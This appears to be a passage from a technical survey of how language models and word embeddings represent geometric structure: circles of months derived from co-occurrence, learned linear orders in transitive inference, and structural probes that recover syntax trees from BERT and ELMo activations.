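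Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to fit a whole number of cycles. Co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between two years. Diaconis and colleagues had used the same exponential to map points on a line to a horseshoe-shaped curve, and the first two components of the years form a similar open curve. Later components have higher frequencies and smaller amplitudes, so they add ripples to the curve.

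The derivation works the same whichever month is number 0. Counting from April or running the calendar backwards leaves every separation unchanged. Similarly, shifting, rotating or mirroring a map preserves the distances between places, so the statistics stay the same. Mathematicians call a set with this property a torsor, which Storan and colleagues describe as "a group that has forgotten its identity element". The group here consists of the shifts by 0 to 11 months. Exactly one of these shifts leads from any month to any other, but no month is the natural zero. Texts may establish a starting point or orientation with phrases such as "the first month" or "north of", but the co-occurrences among the months supply only relations.

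### Reading coordinates from waves

A linear probe gets its frame from its training labels. It can then build the coordinate out of waves, as in the Fourier series for a position x between −1 and 1:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variation in x, the second for 15% and the third for 7%, which explains the R² values given earlier for the circle of dates. The first R waves together leave at most 6/(π²R) of the variation unexplained.

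Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that if a probe uses the first r principal components to predict a position in D dimensions, the bound on its relative squared error shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many components on a timeline (D = 1) but four times as many on a map (D = 2), because waves on a map run in every direction and only those exactly along a coordinate axis help the probe. The bound fits Gurnee and Tegmark's results for probes restricted to a few directions in activation space.

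The proof assumes evenly spaced items on a continuum that wraps around, with slower waves in the earlier components. It covers the best possible fit to all the items, so it doesn't limit the error on new ones. The best probe can amplify faint waves as much as needed, so its score depends on which waves are present, whereas distances between activations depend on how large those waves are.

### US states and missing month pairs

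States aren't evenly spaced, so the formulas for waves don't apply exactly. Karkada and colleagues built a co-occurrence matrix for the 48 contiguous states in which each entry fell exponentially with distance, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, for example from one coast to the other. Similar patterns appeared in Wikipedia word embeddings, in the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. They chose the rate of decline by eye, though they say the choice made little difference to the patterns. They also left out Gemma's first component, which mostly marked states whose names take two tokens, such as New York.

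Gemma's activations for months and years also had the predicted shapes, though tokenization again had an effect. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations.

In a more surprising test, Karkada and colleagues removed the evidence on which the derivation relies. They set the co-occurrence of every two months to the level expected by chance, which made those entries of M* zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted statistics.

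The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. To explain this, the researchers treat the time of year, t, as a hidden variable that affects many words:

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

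Here tᵢ is the time of year when word i is most common, and g is a bump centred on zero. Suppose words occur independently once the time of year t is fixed. Averaging over the year then gives a co-occurrence that depends only on tᵢ − tⱼ, so translation symmetry follows from the model and isn't a separate assumption. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block stays at 12 by 12, so deleting it hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. Limiting the number of dimensions also matters, because vectors with enough dimensions could reproduce the zeros.

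### Musical chords and stars

Months have the symmetry of a circle. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries. One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Musicians can transpose a chord, which moves all its notes by the same interval, or invert it, which turns its intervals upside down and exchanges major and minor. If applying either operation to both chords in a pair doesn't change how often they co-occur, the table of chord pairs is determined by 19 numbers instead of 300. Averaging the entries that should be equal preserved 82% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings preserved nearly as much.

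The theory then predicts that the leading components form the circle of fifths, the traditional arrangement in which C is followed by G, D and A. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings. Because the prediction used averages from the same chorales, this match mainly confirms the symmetry. In a stricter test on held-out chorales, 12 training chorales with the symmetry imposed predicted the embeddings about as well as 50 without it.

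In the second example, *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear fit to the top eight components located objects left out of the fit with a median error of 12° to 21° at best. They asked whether co-occurrence could explain this spherical structure.

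If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the components should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The first three give an object's position on the sphere, and the next five vary twice as fast. Storan and colleagues found the harmonics in this order in five of the seven models. For Mistral Large 2, the first three components had an average cosine of 0.92 with the true positions, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

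Four old astronomy books show a weaker version of the same pattern, with a cosine of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. These four were chosen from 24 because their word statistics correlated with positions in the sky, which makes the match less impressive. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the correlation was only 0.01, since most of the names there had other meanings. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books would produce a sphere as clear as the model's.

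*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) shows that similar reasoning from co-occurrence explains the parallelograms behind word analogies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies this reasoning to hierarchies. Transformers trained on the edges of a graph also develop a geometry that reflects the graph's leading eigenvectors.

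### From word embeddings to large models

All these proofs concern word embeddings, and the evidence that their predictions also fit large language models is empirical. The simplest proof assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues of Wikipedia's matrix are negative. A modified proof allows for them. The predictions get the frequencies and relative sizes of the components right, but usually not their absolute sizes. GPT-2's curve of years departs further from the theory because it places recent years farther apart than earlier ones, which exact translation symmetry wouldn't do.

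Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged attention, the mechanism by which each layer draws on other tokens, for every pair among the 1,000 most common tokens. These averages predicted each token's average activation well, with a cosine above 0.9 through GPT-2's middle layers. Co-occurrence counts predicted these activations less well than measured attention did. In three other models, replacing attention with its average did not affect how well the models predicted text early in training, but it did later. Word statistics may therefore explain a model's average geometry better than its response to a particular sentence.

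Context changes the geometry. When Gemma was given only the word "May", the word's representation stayed away from the circle of months in every layer. After "The month of the year is", it moved toward its proper place over successive layers. The sky sphere almost vanished from the top eight components when Berdnikov and Liokumovich used prompts such as "the temperature of X is". The sphere is also too imprecise to explain how accurately models can give the coordinates of objects in the sky. The sphere was least decodable in gpt-oss-120b, yet the coordinates this model gave when asked were within 1° of the true positions for over 70% of the objects.

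### Whether this is knowledge of the world

On one view, which fits the title of Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models*, geometry learned from word counts describes how people write, so it follows the text where the text and the world differ. For example, the curve of years in Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. A model trained only on the Wikipedia sample with almost no trace of the sky could hardly have learned where the stars are from word pairs.

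The opposing view is that the text has these symmetries because the world does. People write about skiing in December because of the weather, and seasonal words like "skiing" can restore the circle of months even when no sentence mentions two months. Karkada and colleagues call the result "a form of perceptual grounding". Someone who learned geography entirely from books also depends on what other people wrote, but would normally still count as knowing where Brussels is.

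The second view is more convincing about where the information comes from, since distances in the world help cause the word counts. But the circle of months is already in the table of counts, which has no knowledge of the calendar. A stronger claim about a model therefore needs evidence that the model uses the circle, for example to work out which month comes five months after November.

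## Linear orders learned from adjacent comparisons

Transitive inference is the step from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" to "A is taller than C". Psychologists test it by training a person or an animal only on neighbouring pairs (A and B, B and C, and so on), then asking about the other pairs. Researchers now give networks the same test. To pass, a network must answer questions its training never covered, so having an order somewhere in its activations is not enough.

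### The symbolic distance effect

Jean Piaget thought that children couldn't solve such problems before the age of about seven. Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso suspected that younger children simply forgot the premises. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes their 1971 design, in which children practised thoroughly on rods of five lengths, in the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE. Five is the smallest useful number because A is always the longer rod and E always the shorter, so children can answer questions about either without inference, and only the comparison of B with D tests it.

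People usually find these problems easier when the two items are further apart in the order, which is called the symbolic distance effect. If they were linking premises together, those pairs should be harder. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer reported in 1967 that people pick the larger of two digits faster if the digits are far apart. Pigeons, rats and monkeys show the effect too. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* contrasts explanations in which each item acquires its own value with explanations in which the learner combines explicit memories of the pairs.

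### Why separate scores generalise

Suppose a network gives each item a single score and picks the item with the higher one. Training on neighbouring pairs forces A's score above B's, B's above C's, and so on. Because the ordering of numbers is transitive, the network also orders every other pair correctly, with no reasoning at test time.

The sizes of the scores depend on how training chooses among the many solutions. Suppose neighbours must differ by a margin of at least 1. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, then favours the scores with the smallest sum of squares. For n scores with average s̄,

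Σ sᵢ² = n s̄² + (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

where the last sum counts each pair of items once. The first term is smallest when the average is zero. Items k places apart must differ by at least k, so the second term is smallest when every gap between neighbours is exactly 1. Five items therefore get the scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The margin is 1 for neighbours, 2 for B against D and 4 for A against E. Noise in the scores reverses a small margin more often than a large one, which produces the distance effect.

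Singh extends this argument to embeddings. If the network reads the score along one direction, any part of an embedding perpendicular to that direction adds length without changing the score, so the smallest embeddings all lie on a line. In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) got both transitive choices and the distance effect from ordinary least squares, without assuming that the items have an order.

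People and animals also do better on pairs that include an end item. Singh attributes this to the minimum-norm solution, arguing that its gaps are wider at the ends because an end item appears in only one trained pair. But the gaps in that solution are all equal. The end gaps are wider if training trades some margin for smaller scores. For example, minimising the sum of the squared differences between each gap and 1, plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared scores, gives gaps of 0.84, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.84.

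### When the network also codes whole pairs

A network that receives two items together may develop units that respond to one particular pair, such as B with C. A network with only such units would be correct on every trained pair but have no preference on any other. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) measure how much a network codes pairs rather than separate items with a conjunctivity factor α, which ranges from 0 if it codes the two items separately to 1 if it codes only whole pairs.

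Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, write the response to items j and k as rⱼ − rₖ + tⱼₖ. Here r is an item's score, and t is an entry in the lookup table, which is zero for untrained pairs. If the trained pairs must have a margin of exactly 1, the smallest weights are those that minimise

(2/(1 − α)) Σ rⱼ² + (1/α) Σ tⱼₖ²

A typical network with one hidden layer has an α of about 0.15. For five items, this gives scores of about 1.08, 0.46, 0, −0.46 and −1.08. The table supplies the rest of the margin on trained pairs. The margin for B against D is 0.92, slightly less than for trained pairs. At α = 0.5, it falls to 0.18. The order stays correct for any α below 1, but noise can more easily reverse it when the margin is small.

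This result assumes that training changes only how the network uses a fixed internal representation. Lippl and colleagues found that networks in the "rich regime", where training changes the representation too, generalised poorly on this task, although that regime helps on many others.

One exception can damage the order far from where it occurs. Cheng and Lippl analysed nine ranked items with one contradictory fact, that item 6 beats item 4. Scores alone can't represent the loop in which 4 beats 5, 5 beats 6 and 6 beats 4, so the lookup table has to represent it. The scores also have to stay small, and they are smallest when the items before the loop and the items after it are centred separately around zero. The actual solution is a compromise that pulls items 1 to 3 down and items 7 to 9 up. If α is large enough, item 7 ends up above item 3.

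To test whether language models make the same mistake, Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four of them, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on made-up results between sports teams and on the relative strength of poker hands. The models generalised well when the order had no exceptions. With an exception, they still compared items on the same side of the loop better than chance, but their comparisons across it were erratic, and some models scored below 50%. When the researchers trained only the final readout of Qwen3.5-4B, strengthening the penalty on changes to its weights eventually pushed accuracy below chance for item 3 against item 7, but never for item 1 against item 3. This complicates the minimum-norm explanation, because the same preference for small weights that creates a clean order also spreads the errors caused by an exception.

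### Embeddings that collapse onto a line

Singh trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from orders of 10, 15 and 20 items. The networks learned these pairs almost at once. Their accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the items' embeddings gathered around a line. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's rank and its position along the main axis reached 0.96. The networks' confidence grew with the distance between the items in a pair, even when all their answers were correct.

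With further training, however, both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated. Singh reports results from the point when accuracy on those pairs was highest, not from the end of training. No line formed without weight decay, which fits the derivation. But the derivation covers only the optimum and doesn't explain why further training would move the networks away from it.

In the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the digits' order appeared on the second main axis because "0" lay far from the other digits on the first. Singh also fitted separate directions for rank in the digits, the months and a set of size adjectives. Any two of these directions had a cosine below 0.2 at every layer, so the model seems to have no general axis for "more". Singh did not test whether changing an item's position on any of these axes changes the model's answers.

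### Joining two learned orders

In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2023, 34 people learned to rank 12 unfamiliar objects by an invented quality called "brispiness". They learned two separate sets of six, comparing only objects next to each other in the ranking. In tests within each set, they correctly answered 86% of the trained pairs and 97% of the untrained ones. Each extra step in rank between two objects added 3.4 percentage points to accuracy and made responses 72 milliseconds faster.

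The participants had no information about how the two sets compared, but they tended to rank the third object in one set above the fourth in the other. A simple network trained on the same task did this too. The minimum-norm scores predict this result because they are the same for both sets: 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. Activity in parietal and frontal areas of the participants' brains had a matching layout, with the two sets on overlapping lines, although the lines were curved.

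The participants then spent 20 trials learning that the lowest object in the first set ranked above the highest in the second. To rank all the objects correctly, they had to move all six in the first set up and all six in the second down. Many people did this, and the brain activity rearranged into one long line. Median accuracy still fell from 88% to 80%, because others learned the new fact but otherwise kept ranking the sets separately.

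Standard training left the network in the same state as that second group. A comparison between two objects directly adjusts only those two, so the network learned the new fact as an exception. The researchers fixed this by having the network track how certain it was of the relation between each pair of objects, and pass each adjustment on to objects whose relation to the adjusted one was well established. At a suitable setting, the two lines moved apart and joined end to end. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) reports that networks that control their own learning can join orders quickly without training on that task.

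The network in the 2023 experiment formed clean lines in the rich regime, whereas Lippl and colleagues found poor generalisation in that regime. One possible reason for the difference is that the network processed both inputs with the same weights, which makes scoring each item separately the natural solution.

### Learning in weights and learning in context

All these networks stored an order in their weights. Language models can also learn an order from the text in their prompt, without changing their weights. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of learning in small transformers, using orders of seven handwritten characters.

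When the order was the same throughout training, the network stored it in its weights and chose correctly between characters it had never compared with each other. It also showed the distance effect. The main axis of its activations, which accounted for about 41% of their variation, arranged pairs of characters by which came first and how far apart they were in the order.

In the other condition, every training example had a new order, and the input listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers. The network became accurate on neighbouring pairs but failed on other pairs, except those that included an item from either end of the order. It had learned to find the queried pair in the list and copy the answer. Training on distant pairs fixed this, but the network still showed no distance effect.

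Geerts and colleagues then trained a network on linear regression instead, where it had to work out a new linear rule from the examples in each input. Without any training on comparisons, this network could infer orders from listed pairs, and it showed the distance effect. Learning in context can therefore produce an ordered layout, but training on neighbouring pairs alone did not require one.

They also asked seven language models to imagine the items in a question either on a number line or on a circle. Every model except the smallest answered better with the number line, mostly when the stated order conflicted with real-world knowledge. This fits the idea that a linear layout helps, but it doesn't show that the models formed one. A circle is also a misleading hint for a problem about order, so it may have confused the models in other ways.

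### A stored rank or a walk along the chain

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two strategies for comparing two items. The geometric strategy stores a rank for each item in advance and compares the two ranks in one step. The algebraic strategy starts from one queried item and follows the stated relations until it reaches the other.

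The two strategies have opposite distance effects. Suppose each stored rank carries random noise with a standard deviation of one gap. Suppose also that each step of a walk succeeds 95% of the time, and that the learner guesses if a step fails. Accuracy would then be as follows:

| Steps apart | Stored ranks | Walk along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 98% |
| 2 | 92% | 95% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 91% |
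| 6 | over 99.9% | 87% |

Russin and colleagues taught 40 people one order of seven items, then tested them on those items from memory and on new items with the relations displayed. Accuracy rose with distance for the familiar items and fell for the new ones. Response times for the new items increased steeply with distance, while those for the familiar items did not change significantly.

The same contrast appeared in small transformers trained to write out their steps and in most large language models. In 15 of 18 language models, accuracy rose with the distance between items in familiar orders, such as countries ranked by population, and fell with distance in new orders, which ranked named people by invented heights.

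Interventions support the idea that the strategies use different mechanisms. In Qwen3-32B, erasing the direction that encoded the ranking of US states by population made the model less accurate when it answered from memory, but not when it reasoned through relations given in the prompt. Disabling 32 attention heads that read those relations reduced accuracy when the model reasoned from the prompt, but not when it answered from memory. The erasure result shows that a model uses a stored order to answer questions, which is a kind of evidence that Singh's study lacks.

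The strategies can also conflict. When a prompt reversed an order that a small transformer had learned well, the transformer's immediate answers mostly followed the old order. Reasoning step by step corrected them, with more steps needed for pairs farther apart in the order. In another experiment, 99 people judged which of two animals was heavier according to a list of statements. Their accuracy rose with the distance between the animals in the order when the statements matched reality, but fell with distance when the statements were shuffled.

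The strategy a network learns depends on its training data. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared. When a few orders dominated, the networks stored them and did poorly on new ones. When all the orders were about equally common, the networks learned to step through the chain, and over a wide range in between they could do both. Working step by step has limits, however. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that on narrow sets of logic problems with long proofs, models that wrote out their steps did worse than models that answered directly.

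A distance effect is only indirect evidence of the strategy that produces it. The regression-trained network of Geerts and colleagues showed the ordinary distance effect on relations given in context, and Russin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found it in language models. These cases suggest that a network can sometimes build a ranking from its input and then compare ranks. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports that networks trained on transitive inference learned several different solutions. Intervening on a network can distinguish these solutions more directly than measuring its accuracy can.

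### Rank without spacing

Comparisons between neighbours contain no information about how far apart the items are. The five highest mountains are Everest (8,849 metres), K2 (8,611), Kangchenjunga (8,586), Lhotse (8,516) and Makalu (8,485). A network that learned only which of two neighbours is higher would give them the scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. These scores put Everest and K2 as far apart as K2 and Kangchenjunga, though the real differences are 238 and 25 metres.

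The scores preserve only the order along the line and which end is the top. This is less than ordinal preservation, because the scores don't preserve the ranking of distances. Everest is further above K2 than K2 is above Makalu, but the scores put K2 and Makalu three times as far apart as Everest and K2. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding 100 to every score would leave every answer the same.

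The network never received a height, but the best linear prediction of the mountains' heights from these scores has an R² of 0.82. A high R² on a short, ordered list can therefore come from rank alone, so a coordinate probe could easily fail to distinguish rank from height.

It is harder to tell what language models store, because their training text includes actual heights and populations as well as comparisons. Distant pairs would be easier to compare whether a model stored ranks or actual magnitudes. A better test would use pairs that are equally far apart in rank but not in magnitude, such as Everest with K2 and K2 with Kangchenjunga. If the model stores only ranks, the two pairs should be about equally easy, apart from any advantage for items at the ends of the order.

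## Structural probes and distances in syntax trees

Many relations don't fit on a line, such as the dependencies between words in a sentence, which linguists draw as a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in the distances between a language model's activations. Their structural probe is a distance probe, which learns a linear map that makes distances between activations match known distances. Unlike representational similarity analysis, it can find a tree that occupies only some of the activations' dimensions.

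### Path lengths between words

A dependency tree links each word except the root to its head, the word it depends on. In "The cat chased the mouse", the root is "chased". Both nouns depend on it, and each "the" depends on its noun. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cat" is 1 from "chased" and 2 from "mouse", and the two instances of "the" are 4 apart. The words and these distances form a metric space.

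*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives an example of why a language model might need the syntax tree. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" comes just before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away. A model that relied on word order might treat the store as the thing that was out of food, and predict the wrong next sentence.

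### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that the probe worked better when squared distances, rather than plain ones, had to match the path lengths, but they didn't know why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues gave a mathematical reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). Plain straight-line distances can match path lengths only if the tree is a chain without branches. Suppose a head has three dependents, each 1 from the head and 2 from each other. For the first and second to be 2 apart, the head must lie halfway between them. The head must also lie halfway between the first and third, which would put the second and third in the same place, although they should be 2 apart.

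Squared distances avoid this problem. If a chain of three words is placed at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the squared distance is 1 for each link and 1² + 1² = 2 between the two ends. These values equal the path lengths. The towns on a straight road formed the same right angle when the activations preserved the square roots of their distances.

The same construction works for any tree. The root goes at the origin, and each link gets its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Each word goes one unit from its head, in the direction of the link between them. A path of m links consists of m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. The head with three dependents goes at the origin, and its dependents go at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the squared distance between any two dependents is 2.

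An exact layout for n words takes n − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues point out that random directions work almost as well, because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore approximate the layout by placing each word a random step away from its head, without coordinating the steps across the sentence. They also prove that for any power below 2, some trees have no exact layout. They suggest this construction as a simpler alternative to hyperbolic geometry, a curved geometry with more room for branches.

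### Training the probe and recovering a tree

Let hᵢ be the activation for word i, and let B be a matrix that maps activations to a space of k dimensions. The probe's estimate of the distance between words i and j is ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². Training looks for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where d(i, j) is the path length, the outer sum covers the training sentences, and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which contain more pairs, from dominating. The same B has to work for every sentence.

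The estimated distances for a new sentence are rarely whole numbers, so the researchers compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. If the estimates are 0.9 between words A and B, 1.3 between B and C, and 1.8 between A and C, the tree links A to B and B to C. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) notes that a correct ranking of the distances is enough to recover the true tree.

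A second probe estimates depth, the number of links between a word and the root. It uses a separate matrix B, trained so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches the depth of word i. In any linked pair, the shallower word is the head. Unlike the distance probe, the depth probe measures length from the origin, so it depends on a fixed reference point.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on newspaper sentences with known parse trees from the Penn Treebank. They examined BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent network. The table gives the share of links that the probe recovered and the average rank correlation between estimated and true distances.

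| Source of the tree | Correct links | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, with no probe | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Averages of those vectors, with nearby words counting most | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Those vectors after a random, untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
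| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The depth probe identified the root in 90% of sentences at BERT-large's layer 16, compared with 64% for the untrained layer.

The untrained layer is the most informative baseline. It mixes information from different words but has learned nothing about how words combine, and the probe still recovered about 60% of the links. Training that layer therefore adds about 17 points, bringing ELMo's score to 77%.

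The real layouts also differ from the ideal one, in which every link has length 1. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a link in BERT ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

### Correct links and correct distances

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the structural probe with an ordinary parser that used the same matrix B but a different training objective. For each sentence, the parser's loss is the total length of the true tree's links minus that of the minimum spanning tree. The loss is zero when the two trees are the same.

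The researchers tested the parser and the structural probe on multilingual BERT, which was trained on 104 languages. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. The parser only needs to place linked words close together and other words far apart, whereas the structural probe has to estimate every distance. When the researchers converted each predicted tree back into path lengths, the average difference in correlation almost disappeared. A high share of correct links is therefore evidence about which words are neighbours in the tree, but it doesn't show that the activations preserve longer distances.

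This also bears on a claim that BERT encodes some syntax non-linearly. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) replaced the squared distance x = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² with 2 − 2e^(−x/2σ²), where σ is a constant. The new probe had no more weights than the old one and recovered 2.6 to 8.4 points more links in six languages, but its distance correlation was lower than the linear probe's in three of them. They suggest this may be because the new function levels off at 2, so it barely distinguishes one long distance from another. In English, the new probe gained 4.8 points, but the parser had gained more than twice as much on the same model with a linear map, so better link scores don't require a non-linear encoding.

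### A subspace shared across languages

Hewitt and Manning's probes stopped improving once B mapped activations into a space of 64 to 128 dimensions, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024. The part of the activations that B extracts is sometimes called the syntactic subspace.

*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) tested whether multilingual BERT uses the same subspace for different languages. Probes trained on the language being tested recovered 76.8% of links on average across 11 languages. Probes trained only on the other ten recovered 70.4%, while probes on a copy of the model with random layers recovered 52.9%. Transfer was weakest for Chinese, where accuracy fell from 66.3% to 51.3%.

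Word order doesn't explain all of the transfer. French adjectives can come before or after the noun, and probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective first, such as English and German, linked French adjectives to their nouns about equally well in both positions.

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) made the subspaces easier to compare. Any matrix B is equivalent to a rotation, a rescaling of each dimension and a second rotation. The second rotation doesn't affect distances, so their probe learns only the first rotation and the scaling factors. A scaling factor of zero removes a dimension from the distance calculation. The probe did as well as the original on syntax, with both reaching a correlation of 0.84.

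Because several tasks can share one rotation, the researchers could check which dimensions each task used. At layer 16 of BERT-large, distances in the syntax tree used 126 dimensions and distances in WordNet, a taxonomy of word meanings, used 131, with no overlap between the two sets.

### Whether the probe finds the tree or learns it

For BERT-large, a full-size B has over a million weights and is trained on thousands of correct trees. The probe might learn to parse from activations that contain only clues such as each word's part of speech, much as a coordinate probe can learn where France is. A reviewer of the parser comparison objected that a parser's training imposes trees on the activations. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances.

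A control task, which has the same form as the real task but arbitrary answers, can measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The activations contain no such rules, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the rule for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

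On ELMo's first layer, a simple probe that chose each word's head was right 89.0% of the time on real syntax and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6 points. A probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the control than on real syntax. Neither was a structural probe, however, and White and colleagues point out that controls based on single words don't apply to reconstructing whole trees.

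Limisiewicz and Mareček gave every sentence a random tree as a control. The structural probe's distances had a correlation of only 0.24 with distances in the random trees, even on the sentences it was trained on, compared with 0.84 for real trees in new sentences. They suspect that part of the 0.24 comes from the probe learning general properties of trees. Their own probe used 399 dimensions for the random trees and 189 for the real ones.

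The probe therefore can't memorise arbitrary trees, but this doesn't rule out the objection. Real trees follow rules that random ones lack, and a probe could learn these rules from its training sentences. For example, "the" usually links to a noun soon after it. The small rank of B limits what the probe can learn, but it doesn't rule out the objection either, because B still has tens of thousands of weights.

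The probe might also use meaning as a shortcut, since "chef" and "food" are likely to play certain roles in any sentence that contains both. Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is the classic example of a sentence with correct syntax and no sensible meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a test set on this principle and named it after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the words in English sentences with invented ones of the same part of speech and grammatical form, which left the trees unchanged. They then used these sentences to test probes trained on normal ones.

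With the parser-style probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still scored 20.4 points more than a baseline that used only each word and its position. The structural probe's results were weaker. Its distance correlations were compared with those of a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

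Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes partly rely on meaning, but not how much syntax the models encode. Training a probe on normal sentences does not stop it from using clues from meaning. A fairer test would also train it on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. The models may also process unfamiliar words badly. Still, BERT's 20-point lead is hard to explain by meaning alone.

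### Direction, type and the polar probe

In both "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", each noun is one link from the verb and two from the other noun, so distance doesn't distinguish the sentences. Depth doesn't either, because both nouns are one link below the root. But depth does show which of two linked words is the head. Limisiewicz and Mareček combined distance and depth and recovered 77.5% of links with the correct direction, compared with 80.9% when they ignored direction.

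Undirected trees without relation labels are also much easier to guess than rooted, labeled ones. Five words can form only 5³ = 125 undirected trees. Choosing a root and assigning one of 36 grammatical relations to each of the four links raises the number to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion.

The direction of the difference between two words' activations may encode how the words are related, which distance alone does not show. Chi and colleagues subtracted each dependent's vector from its head's within the syntactic subspace, and the results clustered by grammatical relation, although the probe had not been trained on those labels. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a polar probe, which uses distance to determine whether two words are linked and direction to determine how.

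The polar probe adds a second term to the structural probe's loss. For two links with difference vectors s and s′, the term is

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the links have the same grammatical relation and 0 if they don't. Training therefore makes links of the same type parallel and links of different types perpendicular. To classify a new link, the probe finds the average vector for a relation that is most nearly parallel to it. The sign of the cosine then shows which word is the head.

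At layer 16, the polar probe recovered 70.2% of links with the correct type and direction in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-2, this was nearly twice the structural probe's score, and the polar probe was just as good as the structural probe at finding undirected links. A polar probe on a randomly initialised model could not distinguish the types better than chance, so the information came from the trained model. All the sentences were in English, and the probe needed labelled examples of each relation.

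The two parts of the loss can conflict. In "big red dog", both adjectives depend on "dog" in the same way. If links of the same type were exactly parallel and equally long, "big" and "red" would be at the same point, although they are two links apart. The squared-distance construction requires those links to be perpendicular, so the trained probe cannot fully satisfy both parts of the loss whenever a sentence repeats a relation.

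### How the tree forms across layers

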